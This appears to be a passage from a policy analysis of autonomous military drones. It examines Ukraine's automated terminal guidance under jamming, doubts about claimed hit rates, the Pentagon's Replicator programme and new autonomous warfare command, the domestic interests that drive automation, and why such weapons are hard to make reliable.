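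The usual response in Ukraine is automated final guidance. The pilot flies the drone to the area, finds a target on the video and marks it. Software then follows the target in the picture and steers the drone into it, even if the link is lost. Because a person has chosen the target, the Pentagon would normally call such a weapon semi-autonomous.

A pilot can choose a target for the drone only if the target is visible before the link fails. CSIS reports that target-recognition software now locks on at an average of about a kilometre in combat, up from 300 metres, which is well outside a portable jammer's range. But if jamming reaches 5 kilometres, the pilot may lose the video feed before any target is visible, and then only a drone that finds its own target is useful. How much autonomy an attacker wants therefore depends partly on the defender's jamming range.

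Ukraine's long-range attack drones must cross a strip of Russian jamming about 60 kilometres wide along the border, so some of them navigate by comparing sensor readings with stored satellite and terrain data. The Lyutyi, which reportedly accounts for up to 80 percent of successful attacks on Russian oil refineries, flies parts of its route by itself, but its final approach is mainly manual. By contrast, a person flies an FPV drone with automated guidance for most of its route, and software takes over at the end.

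Autonomy is only one answer to jamming. Both armies also fly drones that trail a fibre-optic cable, which a radio jammer cannot affect, though the cable limits their range and can snag. When the American firm Shield AI sent its V-BAT drones to Ukraine in 2024, it at first relied on stronger radio links and rapid changes of frequency. One common Ukrainian guidance system has a mode that needs little or no AI and holds the drone's height, speed and direction until it has flown out of the jammed area.

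These fixes may not last long. IEEE Spectrum's *How Ukraine’s Killer Drones Are Beating Russian Jamming* describes an Estonian team whose carefully tuned drone device became obsolete within three months. The team then developed a navigation system that uses a camera and a neural network and keeps working when every radio and satellite link is jammed.

Russia has the same incentive, because Ukraine jams its drones too. The Institute for the Study of War's June 2025 paper *The Battlefield AI Revolution Is Not Here Yet* describes both sides adding limited machine-vision functions to new drones. Russia's Tyuvik, for example, homes in on a target after an operator has picked it. The V2U goes much further if it selects its own targets, as Ukrainian intelligence claims.

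### Where the 70 to 80 percent comes from

A widely repeated claim is that automated final guidance raises a drone's success rate from 10–20 percent to 70–80 percent. These figures come from Bondar's study for CSIS, which did not test drones. She writes that multiple interviewees from different Ukrainian military organisations and companies agreed that they were correct. Such people know the drones well, but her interviewees also included makers of guidance systems, who benefit if buyers believe high figures.

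The gain from the software depends heavily on the pilot's skill. Operators told Bondar that most missions by small, cheap FPV drones succeed 10 to 15 percent of the time, while highly skilled pilots succeed 30 to 50 percent of the time. If the software achieves 70 to 80 percent, it makes a novice at least about five times as successful, but a skilled pilot only 1.4 to 2.7 times as successful. In her summary, she writes that drones become three to four times more likely to succeed, which is near the cautious end of her figures.

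It is also unclear what total the percentages are based on. Suppose an army launches 100 drones, loses 40 before their software locks on to a target, and hits targets with 45 of the other 60. The success rate is 75 percent counted from lock-on, but 45 percent counted from launch. A fair comparison would have to count both kinds of drone from launch, against similar targets and under similar jamming.

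Hitting a target also does not always destroy it. According to the study, operators expect these drones to strike within a "reasonable radius". The software will probably hit a tank, but it may miss the weak spot a good pilot would have aimed for. Automated guidance very likely helps, especially inexperienced pilots under heavy jamming, but the size of the benefit is still an informed estimate by people who use and sell the systems.

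### How many drones have it

In 2024 Ukraine began buying 10,000 drones with AI features, about half a percent of the nearly 2 million drones it built that year. Breaking Defense (2025) reported in March Bondar's estimate that the Ukrainian military wanted AI guidance on at least half of the drones it would buy that year. The article called this "easily a twelve-fold increase in killing power". That figure is hard to reproduce, because if half of a fleet of the same size became four times as likely to hit, total hits would be two and a half times as high.

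The estimate describes a goal, and Ukraine does not seem to have published the share it achieved in 2025 or 2026. Other Ukrainian figures allow a rough check. The country was on course to receive about 3 million FPV drones in 2025, according to Kyiv Independent's *Ukraine on track to receive total of 3 million FPV drones*. Its defence ministry counted 819,737 video-confirmed drone hits that year, according to Military Times' *Ukraine says more than 80% of enemy targets now destroyed by drones* (2026). That is about 27 hits for every 100 FPV drones supplied.

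If half the drones had carried automated guidance, and 75 percent of those and 15 percent of the rest had succeeded, there would have been about 45 hits per 100 drones. So either far fewer than half had it, or it helps less than the interviewees believed. This check is crude. Many drones were probably still in storage at the end of the year, which would lower the hit rate, but the count of hits also includes drones that are not FPVs, some of which can attack repeatedly.

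The targets may be part of the explanation. Nearly 240,000 of the hits were on soldiers and about 29,000 were on heavy vehicles. CSIS says one of the most widely used guidance systems works best against large targets such as tanks and artillery. Guidance that is excellent against tanks would have helped with only a small part of what Ukraine's drones did in 2025. By 2026 automated guidance was a normal part of the war, but the public evidence does not show that most drones have it.

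### Many drones and few operators

Ukraine shows that a country can use enormous numbers of drones even when a person pilots each one. Three million drones a year is about 8,200 a day. If each crew launches five a day, Ukraine needs about 1,650 crews. At three to six people per crew, that is roughly 5,000 to 10,000 people, which is feasible for an army of hundreds of thousands.

The number of available pilots limits how many drones can attack at the same time. A force that wants 1,000 drones to reach an enemy fleet within the same few minutes needs 1,000 pilots, each with a working video link, unless one person can manage several aircraft.

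The number of drones one operator can look after depends on how long each can be left alone. If a drone flies unattended for nine minutes and then needs one minute of attention, an operator can look after ten. To look after 1,000 at a minute each, the operator would have to leave every drone alone for more than 16 hours. This works only if the drones need attention at different times. If all ten find targets at once, the last one waits nine minutes for a decision, by which time its target may have gone.

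Large groups of drones must also avoid duplicating one another's work. If ten drones each pick one of ten vehicles to attack at random, they will choose only about 6.5 different vehicles on average, because some will pick the same one. Drones that shared their choices could cover all ten. This coordination is the main attraction of a swarm. The Congressional Research Service's *DOD Replicator Initiative* (2026) describes a swarm as a group of uncrewed systems that coordinate autonomously to accomplish a mission, which excludes a thousand drones flown by a thousand pilots.

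A drone that can finish its attack alone doesn't need a radio link that an enemy could jam, but drones in a swarm usually have to communicate to divide up targets in flight. Short links between neighbouring drones may be harder to jam than a long link to a pilot, but an enemy will try to jam them too. If the drones lose contact with one another, each may pick its target at random.

Public evidence of working swarms is thin. Bondar found in 2025 that Ukrainian forces had run small experiments but had not fielded true swarms. In December 2024, Ukrainian forces attacked Russian positions near Lyptsi, north of Kharkiv, with dozens of ground robots and FPV drones and no infantry, but people steered the machines remotely. In *The AI Risk Spectrum* (Grey and Segerie, 2025), a Ukrainian commander makes a stronger claim, that his forces already conduct "fully robotic operations without human intervention".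 He may mean operations like the one near Lyptsi, with no soldiers at the front but many controlling the machines from a few kilometres away.

Automation can also relieve a shortage of pilots by shortening their training, without giving each pilot more drones to fly. Soldiers can learn to use automated functions in 30 minutes to a day, CSIS reports, whereas flying an FPV drone by hand takes many hours of practice. If almost any soldier can become an adequate pilot, an army has less need for swarms.

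The United States still has trouble with the variety of its drones. Lieutenant General Steven Marks, who runs the Defense Autonomous Warfare Group, described a special forces exercise in which troops used six to eight drone systems, each requiring different skills. He wants to standardise on one or two, according to Breaking Defense's *‘Truly concerns me’: DAWG director warns funding lapse could kill ‘momentum’* (2026). A more versatile drone would help, as would common controls.

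### When the task changes in flight

Suppose a drone flies out to attack a rocket launcher and finds it gone, with a fuel truck and a bus parked nearby. A pilot with a working link can ask a commander or keep looking. Without a link, the drone can go home, destroy itself or attack something else. The first two need only a simple rule. If the drone attacks something else, its software chooses the target as well as how to hit it. To choose well, the software must recognise many kinds of object and judge which are both worth attacking and lawful to attack.

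Ukraine's long-range drones mostly avoid the problem by attacking things that cannot move, such as refineries, so people can plan the flight in advance. A Lyutyi operator told Bondar that he usually receives a mission plan of 15 to 20 pages that describes the flight minute by minute. Long-range drones often follow routes with more than 1,000 waypoints to avoid air defences. This planning takes a lot of human work.

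When the target does move, people have generally done the adapting. In a 2024 demonstration, Ukrainian forces flew a V-BAT 95 kilometres into contested territory, where it located a battery of Buk anti-aircraft missiles. Shield AI's software helped the aircraft track its position without satellite navigation. The aircraft then relayed the coordinates, and a rocket launcher and its crew carried out the strike.

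The Fourth Law, a Ukrainian company, already mass-produces a module that automates a drone's final guidance, and it plans to automate bomb release, target recognition, navigation without GPS, and take-off and landing. It hopes that a pilot will eventually only have to launch the drone and give it a point on the map. Such a drone could be fully autonomous but not very versatile, since it might only be able to fly to a place and bomb what it recognises. Harpy, which hunts only radars, has been autonomous but not versatile for decades.

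According to the Institute for the Study of War, developers prefer to add functions one at a time because machine learning is easier to put on a drone when the task is specific and predictable and needs little computing power. Ukrainian firms train small models on small datasets and retrain them often, because Russia keeps changing its camouflage and decoys. In effect, engineers redesign the weapon frequently instead of making it versatile. This also limits what each version must do, and every added task would mean more conditions to test.

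That method suits Ukraine, where the front line supplies new data every day. It would be much less useful to a country in the first week of a war, whose models had never been trained on the enemy's decoys.

### Replicator

The best-known American attempt to buy autonomous systems in large numbers is Replicator, which Kathleen Hicks, then deputy defense secretary, announced on August 28, 2023. She wanted the Pentagon to shift towards systems that were "small, smart, cheap, and many" (Bajak, 2023, *Pentagon’s ‘Replicator’ gambit may speed decisions on lethal autonomy*). The goal was to field thousands of them within 24 months, in several domains such as air and sea, to help offset China's larger numbers of ships, missiles and troops. The Pentagon called the systems "attritable", meaning cheap enough to lose.

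In *Move Fast and Scale* (Hicks and Sherman, 2026), Hicks and her former speechwriter say China's rapid military build-up was the programme's main motive, but they also describe a plan to force change on a slow bureaucracy. In June 2023 an adviser proposed that the Pentagon's leaders concentrate on one ambitious project that would set an example. The team at first called the idea a "Trojan Horse", and chose uncrewed systems later. Rivalry with China explains the urgency, and drones were partly a convenient test of whether the Pentagon could buy anything quickly.

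The programme cost about $1 billion over two years. Its known purchases included the Switchblade 600 loitering munition, several small aircraft and an uncrewed submarine. The Pentagon was therefore seeking versatility from a varied fleet rather than from any single machine. A second round of purchases in 2024 put more emphasis on software for communication and coordination, and seven companies won contracts to supply it.

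Replicator probably missed its August 2025 deadline. T.S. Allen, who had directed this part of the programme, said his team had helped supply "hundreds of drones to warfighters" and suggested that thousands more were on contract, according to DefenseScoop (2025). He had left about two months before the deadline, so his remark is not a final count. The Congressional Research Service later wrote, citing a former official, that the Pentagon had fielded only hundreds by the deadline. The Washington Times (2025) also put the total at hundreds but noted that the exact number was classified. Hicks and Sherman, who had left office in January, write that they "cannot say for sure" whether the programme met its goal.

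Defense One's *The Pentagon's $54 billion bet on autonomous warfare* (2026) reports that the Pentagon dissolved Replicator in late 2025, but Hicks and Sherman quote the American commander in the Indo-Pacific saying in December that it was "very much alive". Both can be right, because the Defense Autonomous Warfare Group absorbed the programme and carried on much of its work. By April 2026 the group was testing "orchestration tools for autonomy" with companies, a Pentagon official said in Breaking Defense's *Pentagon officials broadly detail $55 billion drone plan under DAWG* (2026).

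Outsiders cannot tell how many systems the group has fielded since then, because all of them were classified, as Marks said in September 2026. He also warned that the group would lose momentum without new funding, and nearly all of the funding requested for it depended on the reconciliation bill. It is also unclear how many people it will take to operate thousands of uncrewed systems, which the Congressional Research Service still listed as an open question for Congress in January 2026.

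### Whether cheap volume matters more

Sceptics can argue that Ukraine has gained more from buying millions of simple drones than from automating them, since drones have transformed the war while most of them still had pilots. In September 2026 Mykhailo Fedorov, Ukraine's former defence minister, said drones accounted for 95 percent of battlefield strikes (Thomas, *Drones accounting for over 95% of strikes*, 2026). Ukraine contracted for about $8 billion of drones in the first half of 2026, twice as much as a year earlier, and FPVs made up the largest share (Euromaidan Press, *Ukraine contracted $8 billion in drones this year*, 2026).

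*Confronting the Barriers to AI Diffusion in the U.S. Military* (Steckler, 2026) finds that the American armed forces, too, mostly use AI for narrow tasks, such as processing data for intelligence and targeting, and that drones still need significant pilot involvement. Steckler, a former Army aviation officer, blames bureaucracy, culture and weak industry as well as technical limits, so slow adoption does not prove that versatile drones would be useless.

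The choice between volume and autonomy also depends on price. The Fourth Law's guidance module costs about $50 to $100. Suppose a simple drone costs $500 and hits 15 percent of the time, so that each hit costs about $3,300. Adding $100 of guidance pays for itself if the hit rate rises to 18 percent. At 75 percent, each hit would cost $800. Guidance this cheap would be worth buying even if the published claims were greatly exaggerated, so Ukraine can have both volume and a narrow form of autonomy, provided the other hardware the guidance needs is also cheap and there are enough parts.

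Against the same targets, a versatile $10,000 drone that never missed would still cost three times as much per hit as the simplest drone, unless it could return and attack again. To justify its price, it would have to do things that cheap drones cannot, such as finding a ship far out in the Pacific after losing contact with its operators. The Congressional Research Service questioned whether Replicator's systems had the range for that region or could cope with its weather.

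## Money, institutions and politics inside states

A state could automate its weapons even if no rival did, because many people inside it would gain. Firms win orders, officers get new units to command, legislators bring factories to their districts, and presidents can use force with less risk to their troops. These people may also sincerely fear an enemy, so it is hard to tell what they would do without that fear.

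### Few winners, many payers

Jon Lindsay, a political scientist, argues that the push for military AI arises because a few contractors and government offices receive most of the gains, while the whole public shares the cost. Outsiders cannot easily judge the technical claims, so sellers promise more than the technology can deliver.

Suppose a $1 billion programme does nothing for the country's defence. It costs each of about 160 million American taxpayers a little over $6, and hardly anyone will study a defence budget to save that much. A contractor that keeps 10 percent as profit earns $100 million, so it can sensibly spend several million on lobbyists and demonstrations. The office that runs the programme will usually take the contractor's side, because its staff and budget also depend on whether the programme is funded.

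Firms can promise too much even if they are all honest. Suppose five firms offer drones that would all hit their targets half the time in battle. The firms' engineers cannot know this, and they estimate 40, 45, 50, 55 and 60 percent. The estimates are right on average, but an office that cannot check them will probably buy the drone with the 60 percent estimate and find that it hits less often than promised. A firm that exaggerates is even more likely to win the contract. Independent testing before the purchase would solve much of the problem.

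The success of commercial AI makes promises about military AI easier to believe. Lindsay's *War Is from Mars, AI Is from Venus* points out that commercial systems have plentiful data, many chances to train, and laws that their makers and users obey. Wars are rare and confusing, and no court can make an enemy follow the rules. A senator whose phone recognises faces reliably may therefore expect too much from a drone that has to recognise tanks. Insiders sometimes correct such expectations, as the computer scientist David Parnas did when he resigned from a missile-defence panel and published his objections, but few want to give up their jobs.

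However, makers of crewed fighters also gain a great deal from government orders, and outsiders cannot easily judge their claims either. Concentrated gains can therefore explain why governments overpay for weapons in general, but they explain automation only if someone gains more from automated weapons than from crewed ones.

### Firms that need a large buyer

Young defence firms have the clearest financial stake in automation. Lockheed Martin can sell the US Air Force an F-35 or a drone, but Anduril sells hardly anything that carries a crew. Anduril also develops many products with its investors' money before it has a customer, so they bear the loss if the Pentagon buys something else. Older contractors usually wait for the government to pay for development.

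Venture investors valued Anduril at $14 billion in August 2024 and at $30.5 billion in June 2025. Its revenue in 2024 was about $1 billion. In mid-2025 the stock market valued Lockheed at roughly one and a half times its annual sales. At that ratio, Anduril would need to sell about $20 billion a year to justify its June 2025 valuation. Lower sales would be enough if it became more profitable than Lockheed, as its investors presumably hope.

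Even a famous contract would provide only a small part of the $20 billion a year in question. If Anduril built 150 of the drone fighters the Air Force wants, at an assumed $30 million each, the order would be worth $4.5 billion, spread over several years. To reach $20 billion a year, the firm needs the Pentagon to change what it buys. The administration's 2027 request of roughly $74 billion for drones and defences against them would be a change of about the right size.

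Software firms also depend on the Pentagon's plans, but they can grow without replacing any aircraft. In May 2024 Palantir won a contract worth up to $480 million for the Maven Smart System, and a year later the Pentagon raised the limit to almost $1.3 billion. In August 2025 the US Army signed an agreement that lets it buy up to $10 billion of Palantir's software and services over ten years. The government may spend much less than these limits.

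Some of the people who sell such technology also advise the government on what it will need. On September 30, 2026, Hegseth announced Project Meridian, a study meant to identify the technologies that American forces must master. Vincent (2026), in *U.S. creates new Autonomous Warfare Command*, reports that Elon Musk, Anduril co-founder Palmer Luckey and former House Speaker Newt Gingrich will direct it. Musk and Luckey know a lot about building hardware quickly, and the study might well be worse without such people. But they will profit if it recommends the kinds of things their companies make.

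Firms sometimes oppose military uses of their products. Google left Project Maven after its employees protested, and Anthropic has clashed with the Pentagon over limits on the use of its models. Both companies have large civilian businesses, so they can afford to lose a military customer, unlike a firm that makes only weapons.

### Congress and the one-third target

Congress set targets for unmanned weapons long before most of these firms existed. Beard records that it passed the defence authorisation act for fiscal year 2001 in October 2000. The act set a goal that one third of aircraft for deep strikes, meaning attacks far behind enemy lines, should be unmanned by 2010, and one third of ground combat vehicles by 2015.

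This law is good evidence that a state can want automation without a rival to match, because when it was passed the Soviet Union had been gone for almost nine years, no likely enemy had a comparable drone fleet, and the attacks of September 11 were still more than ten months away. John Warner, the Republican chairman of the Senate Armed Services Committee, championed the targets. He believed the American public would no longer accept the casualties of earlier wars.

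The armed forces missed both targets. In 2010 every American aircraft designed to strike deep inside defended territory had a crew. The Pentagon had ended a joint Air Force and Navy programme for an unmanned combat aircraft in 2006. The Navy carried on alone and landed an experimental drone on an aircraft carrier in 2013, but in 2016 it turned the planned successor into a tanker for refuelling crewed jets. Only about 5 percent of the American drones in Zenko's count could carry weapons, so counting every drone would make the record look better than it was.

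The Army did even worse with vehicles. Its main hope was Future Combat Systems, a huge modernisation programme that included armed robots, but the defense secretary, Robert Gates, cancelled the programme's vehicles in 2009. On October 1, 2026, the acting Army secretary, Adam Telle, ordered the service to speed up its work on autonomous combat vehicles and field them by fiscal year 2028 (National Law Review, *Pentagon Seeks to Advance Autonomous Warfare Through Project Agincourt*), 13 years after Congress's deadline.

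The wish to automate arose even without a military rival, but it achieved little without one. It was the demand for surveillance in Afghanistan and Iraq that led to the production of thousands of drones. Legislators also risk very little by setting a target for automation, whereas their voters can lose jobs if they stop buying a crewed aircraft. The F-35, for example, has suppliers in almost every US state.

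Newer firms have begun to build the same kind of support. When Anduril announced its Ohio factory in January 2025, it promised about 4,000 jobs. If it delivers them, the state's senators will have a reason besides competition with China to vote for drone funding.

### Casualties and recruits

Presidents have their own reason to favour uncrewed weapons. Zenko found with drone strikes that leaders use force more readily when it does not endanger their own people. The Pentagon's Defense Innovation Unit, which buys commercial technology, says in *Autonomous Warfare* that it wants to "substitute machines, fires and electrons for our troops in harm's way".

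This motive explains uncrewed weapons better than autonomous ones. A pilot in Nevada who flies a Reaper over Yemen is already safe, so letting the aircraft choose its own targets would not make the pilot any safer. It explains autonomy only where operators must work near the front, as Ukraine's often do, or where an enemy can cut the control link and force a commander to send soldiers instead.

Uncrewed weapons do not automatically save labour, so a military short of soldiers has more reason to automate decisions as well as movement. The US Air Force once estimated that it needed 168 people to keep a single Predator in the air for 24 hours, including mechanics and the analysts who studied its video. An air force short of people therefore has a reason to automate the analysis and some of the flying too. Lindsay describes a general pattern in which computers have rarely just replaced people,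 because someone has to build, repair and manage them, and the new machines create new things to do.

South Korea's armed forces shrank from about 560,000 people in 2019 to about 450,000 in 2025, mainly because the country has fewer young men. South Korea would probably want machines to guard its border even if North Korea's army did not change. But it might not want them if North Korea had no army, so even here the domestic motive depends on a threat.

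In the United States, the dates fit the recruiting explanation less well. The Army fell 15,000 short of its recruiting goal in 2022 and missed its goal again in 2023, but met its goals in 2024 and 2025. The administration made its very large request for autonomous weapons in 2026, after recruiting had recovered. The earlier shortage can hardly explain the timing of that request, though planners may still worry about another shortage.

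### The new American command

American plans for an organisation to run autonomous warfare became much more ambitious during 2026. On April 29, Hegseth told a House committee that the Pentagon would soon announce a "sub-unified command", which is a command within a larger one (Inside Government Contracts, *The Pentagon's New Sub-Unified Command for Autonomous Warfare*, 2026). In June, the Senate Armed Services Committee proposed a command led by a four-star general, the highest rank in normal use (Novelly, *Senators want a new robot warfare-focused combatant command*, 2026).

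Hegseth announced his own four-star version, the Autonomous Warfare Command or AutoWarCom, on September 30. *Hegseth Unveils Six Major Initiatives at Quantico Speech* (2026) restates the Pentagon's official announcement, which promises a "functional combatant command" by October 1, 2027. That is the same level as the command that runs special operations. In the same speech Hegseth announced plans to cut the number of generals and admirals by 20 percent, so officers have good reason to compete for a new four-star post.

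AutoWarCom is separate from the smaller Autonomous Warfare Command that U.S. Southern Command, the regional headquarters for Latin America, had set up in April (*Southcom establishes Autonomous Warfare Command*, 2026). The similar names may be a coincidence, but a headquarters that wants resources has good reason to use a popular label for its work.

The larger command did not yet exist when Hegseth announced it. National Law Review calls it "a concept" and says the president can create it under existing law, provided he notifies Congress within 60 days. The Senate would have to confirm its commander, and the independent spending and buying powers Hegseth described may require a new law. Cancian writes in *Reshaping Defense* (2026) that all of Hegseth's September initiatives face a long process and some face opposition.

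The Department of Defense's *Establishment of the Direct Reporting Portfolio Manager for Unmanned Systems* gave an office created in June oversight of the Defense Autonomous Warfare Group and a counter-drone task force, but left the staff of both where they were. According to National Law Review, the armed services will probably also keep most of the money for buying weapons. The new office can recommend where money should go while the older organisations keep the power to spend it, which is a common bargain in bureaucracies.

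The services have found new roles for themselves in the plan. *Hegseth, service secretaries discuss ‘generational change’ of Autonomous Warfare Command* (Myers and Tucker, 2026) reports that each will set up its own branch of the command. The Army is also creating a Futures and Autonomous Systems Command and expanding its career fields for specialists in uncrewed systems. In ten years, some colonels may have spent their whole careers in autonomous warfare, and they will defend its budget even if the threat has shrunk.

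In Military Times' *Hegseth announces new four-star command for autonomous warfare* (2026), Hegseth publicly justifies the command by saying that war is changing faster than the Pentagon process that supports it, and by pointing to Ukraine's ability to adapt its weapons quickly. These are sensible reasons to reform how the Pentagon buys drones, but it is less obvious that they require another four-star headquarters, which could also slow decisions down.

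The command also gives the administration an argument for more money. In the speech announcing it, Hegseth again urged Congress to pass the $350 billion reconciliation package, according to Yeni Şafak's *US defense chief creates four-star Autonomous Warfare Command*. Myers (2026) reports in *Funding, force-structure issues could hinder Hegseth's new autonomous command* that the command's start-up funds were to come from a reconciliation bill, whose passage was in doubt in late October.

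With such a large increase, nobody would have to choose between drones and crewed weapons. Hegseth said the armed forces need both expensive weapons and masses of cheap ones, which he called a "high-low mix". This may be good strategy, since an enemy has to prepare for both. But a defense secretary might say the same thing just to avoid a fight with the services and their suppliers. If the extra money does not arrive, he will have to choose, and his choice will show his priorities much more clearly.

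### Public money and private firms in China

China's government also offers firms money to work on military technology, but it relies less on private investors. Under a policy it calls military-civil fusion, it tries to bring civilian companies and universities into defence work through subsidies, tax breaks and contracts. It also uses guidance funds, which invest public money in favoured industries and try to attract private money as well. By early 2020 Chinese officials had created more than 1,700 of these funds, most for civilian purposes.

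In the United States, investors can fund a drone first and then try to persuade the Pentagon that it needs it. In China, officials more often choose which industry to support before firms compete for that support. A Chinese drone maker may therefore lobby less for a change in military strategy, but it has a strong incentive to describe its product in terms that fit the latest government plan.

Overselling could easily be worse under this system. A local official who has put public money into a firm does not want to report that its drones don't work, and China has no opposition legislators or independent newspapers to find out. In 2024 the Communist Party expelled Li Shangfu, a former defence minister who had earlier been in charge of buying the armed forces' equipment, and accused him of taking bribes. The accusation may have had political motives, but private interests very probably influence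 China's weapons purchases.

The Chinese case shows that Lindsay's mechanism requires only that some people gain from a programme while others pay for it and cannot check it, even without venture capital or elections. Outsiders cannot say how much of China's spending the mechanism explains, because its military AI budgets are secret.

### Resistance from inside

The American armed forces have automated slowly, which is surprising if domestic interests push so hard for automation. Steckler examines eight bottlenecks in the adoption of AI, using autonomous drones as his example. He draws on his own Army service and on interviews with people in the Pentagon, the Ukrainian armed forces, industry and universities. He argues that the cultural, bureaucratic and industrial obstacles arose from decades of American military superiority.

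Many of the obstacles to adopting drones would remain even if every general wanted them. American firms would need replacements for Chinese components to produce autonomous drones in very large numbers, and Steckler writes that these replacements do not yet exist. The armed forces would also have to change their doctrine, training, units and supply chains to use the drones well, and people would need years to learn their new jobs.

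Attachment to crewed weapons adds to the delay. Pilots have traditionally run the US Air Force, and officers who have spent 20 years flying are unlikely to welcome a plan to replace crewed aircraft. In 2008 Gates complained that getting the services to send more surveillance aircraft, including drones, to the wars in Iraq and Afghanistan had been "like pulling teeth". The services were slow even though they were fighting wars and the drones already worked.

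More recently, the Army ordered a unit in Europe that specialised in drone warfare to become an ordinary infantry battalion again. Members of Congress from both parties asked for an explanation, according to Scripps News' *Hegseth announces a new drone command and cuts to 20% of generals*. The order is weak evidence of hostility to drones, because it may have had a good reason, such as a shortage of infantry. It does show that an announcement in Washington may change little in a battalion abroad.

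This resistance is consistent with the idea of concentrated gains, because the makers and users of crewed weapons are themselves a small group with a lot to lose. They also have an advantage because their jobs already exist. An F-35 worker in Texas knows which job a cut would threaten, while people who might one day work in a drone factory don't know it yet. Overall, domestic interests may therefore slow automation for years, then speed it up once the new firms have enough workers and supporters in Congress.

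A military service can also be right to resist a new drone, since it may know about problems with weather, maintenance and enemy jamming that the seller has left out. Steckler wants faster adoption but still warns the Pentagon against gutting its testing capacity or carelessly handing lethal decisions to machines, because soldiers will not use weapons they do not trust.

He expects the barriers to remain large in peacetime and even in a limited war, but thinks a total war against an enemy such as China would reduce most of them. If so, fear of a rival matters more than contracts and careers, because those exist in peacetime too. This is a forecast, though Ukraine's experience supports it. Ukraine's army adopted drones very quickly once it was fighting for the country's survival, but it also had fewer expensive crewed weapons for its officers to protect from replacement.

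### Telling domestic interest from fear

Fear of a rival and domestic interests both tend to raise spending on autonomous weapons, so a rise in spending is poor evidence of which one is driving a programme. Suppose an observer starts out thinking that each is equally likely to be the main cause. If spending would rise 90 percent of the time when fear is the main cause and 80 percent of the time when domestic interests are, a rise in spending increases the probability of fear only from 50 percent to 0.9/(0.9 + 0.8), or about 53 percent. Better evidence would be something much more likely under one cause than the other.

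A government's response to a failed test may help show whether it is buying a weapon out of fear or mainly to serve domestic interests. A government that fears an attack wants to know whether the weapon works, because its soldiers will depend on it. A contractor or programme office can lose the whole programme if the weapon fails, so it will prefer an easy test or a second chance. Suppose the two motives are equally likely, and that a frightened government cancels a weapon after a bad test 60 percent of the time, while one that mainly serves domestic interests does so 20 percent of the time. A cancellation then raises the probability of fear from 50 to 75 percent. This evidence is most useful in peacetime, since a government that expects to fight next month may use a bad weapon because it has nothing else.

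Who runs the tests therefore matters. The Senate committee's bill would give its proposed robotics command its own budget line and let it run operational tests, which are done under realistic conditions. Users often understand a weapon better than distant inspectors do, so this arrangement could produce faster and more realistic tests. But the command would also be judging weapons whose success justified its existence.

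What a government buys can also help show why it is spending. If fear of China were the main motive, the United States would probably spend heavily on motors, batteries and other parts that it now gets from China, because a war would cut off the supply. Such parts have few champions in the armed forces and bring little prestige. Spending on finished drones fits either explanation, especially if the drones are made in a powerful senator's state.

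It would also help to compare two states that face the same dangerous neighbour when only one has a large drone industry. Both would buy drones if fear drove their purchases, but the one with the industry would buy far more if domestic interest did. A researcher would have to allow for price, since a country that makes drones can often buy them more cheaply.

Even good evidence may not separate the two causes for long, because spending for domestic reasons can frighten other states. Within hours of Hegseth's speech, China's state news agency reported the new command and the plan to triple spending on autonomous warfare (Xinhua, *U.S. defense secretary unveils new "Autonomous Warfare Command"*, 2026). An officer in Beijing cannot know how much of that money is for jobs in Ohio or a general's career, and would be rash to assume that the drones will never be used against China. If China then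 builds more drones, American officials who wanted theirs for domestic reasons will be able to cite a real threat.

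## Why reliability is hardest where automation is most wanted

Fear of a rival or a senator's interest in factory jobs can get an autonomous weapon built, but they don't make it reliable. Engineers do that by collecting data about the conditions the weapon will face, testing it in those conditions and correcting what goes wrong. All three steps tend to be harder in the settings where armed forces most want automation.

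| Feature of the setting | Why it makes automation attractive | What it does to reliability |
|---|---|---|
| **Little time** | Machines react faster than people | Nobody can correct a mistake before it does harm |
| **Novelty** | Nobody can write orders in advance for every situation | Developers have no data about situations that have never occurred |
| **Lost communications** | A pilot cannot fly the weapon | Nobody can stop the weapon, or learn how it failed |
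| **An adapting enemy** | Software may respond sooner than a staff can issue new orders | Old data and old test results stop applying |

This tendency has exceptions. Little time and lost communications mainly prevent people from correcting a weapon in use, but a navy can still test a fast weapon many times before a war. Novelty and an adapting enemy reduce reliability more because they make the tests less informative. Reliability should be hardest to achieve where all four features occur together, as they might in the first days of a war between two well-equipped states.

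### Parnas and the program nobody could test

In March 1983 Ronald Reagan asked American scientists to make nuclear missiles "impotent and obsolete", which led to the Strategic Defense Initiative, often called Star Wars. Its computers would have had to detect a Soviet attack, tell warheads from decoys and direct weapons at the warheads. In *Software Aspects of Strategic Defense Systems*, Parnas (1985) explained why he had resigned from the panel advising on the software. He did not object to weapons research in general, and had worked on software for military aircraft for more than eight years.

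Parnas began with a difference between software and most other engineering. An engineer who tests a beam under 10 tonnes and then 20 can be fairly sure how it will behave under 15, because a small change in load causes a small change in strain. Software tests don't justify the same confidence, because a program could track 999 missiles perfectly and fail at 1,000 if its list has room for only 999.

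Testing usually makes up for this. Parnas wrote that nobody had ever installed a large software system without extensive tests under realistic conditions. Even a minor change to an aircraft's program required ground tests and then flight tests, and bugs still appeared in battle. A realistic test of the missile defence would have required something close to a nuclear attack. The designers also had to make assumptions about how enemy missiles and decoys would behave, and the Soviet Union could change some of that behaviour on the day of an attack.

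Armed forces often fix faulty software in the field. Parnas described programmers flown to navy ships by helicopter, and debugging notes on the walls of trucks that carried computers in Vietnam. He thought software became reliable only through such repairs. A missile attack would last 30 to 90 minutes, too little time for anyone to find and fix a bug.

He did not expect spare computers to solve the problem either. If each of two computers fails 1 percent of the time, and the failures are independent, both fail only once in 10,000 times. But if the same explosion or bug disables both, the second computer adds almost no reliability.

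Parnas argued that nobody would have had a good reason to believe beforehand that the defence would work, even if it then worked perfectly. His objection is strongest for a system that must work the first time, in a short war, against weapons it has never encountered. It is much weaker for Iron Dome, because Israel has faced real rockets for years and engineers can improve the software between attacks.

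### Data and judgment

Machine learning has removed one of the difficulties Parnas faced, since developers no longer have to write every rule by hand, but it makes them more dependent on examples. In *Artificial Intelligence in War*, Goldfarb and Lindsay (2020) divide a decision into parts that include prediction and judgment. Prediction means filling in missing information from available data, such as whether it will rain. Judgment means deciding how much each outcome matters, such as whether getting wet is worse than carrying an umbrella. AI has made prediction much easier, which makes good data and sound judgment more valuable.

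Their table sorts military tasks by whether people have both.

| | Plentiful data | Sparse data |
|---|---|---|
| **Clear goal** | Machines have the advantage: logistics and administration | Automation is risky: targeting errors |
| **Difficult judgment** | People and machines work together: intelligence and planning | People have the advantage: strategy and command |

The combination of a clear goal and sparse data is the most dangerous for weapons. "Destroy enemy rocket launchers" is easy to state, so the task looks ready for automation. But if the developers had only a few pictures of launchers, the weapon will also attack water tankers. Goldfarb and Lindsay also expect that when a machine solves one problem well, enemies will respond by giving it a different one. In a later article, *Prediction and Judgment* (2021), they conclude that armed forces that rely more on AI will depend more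 on people.

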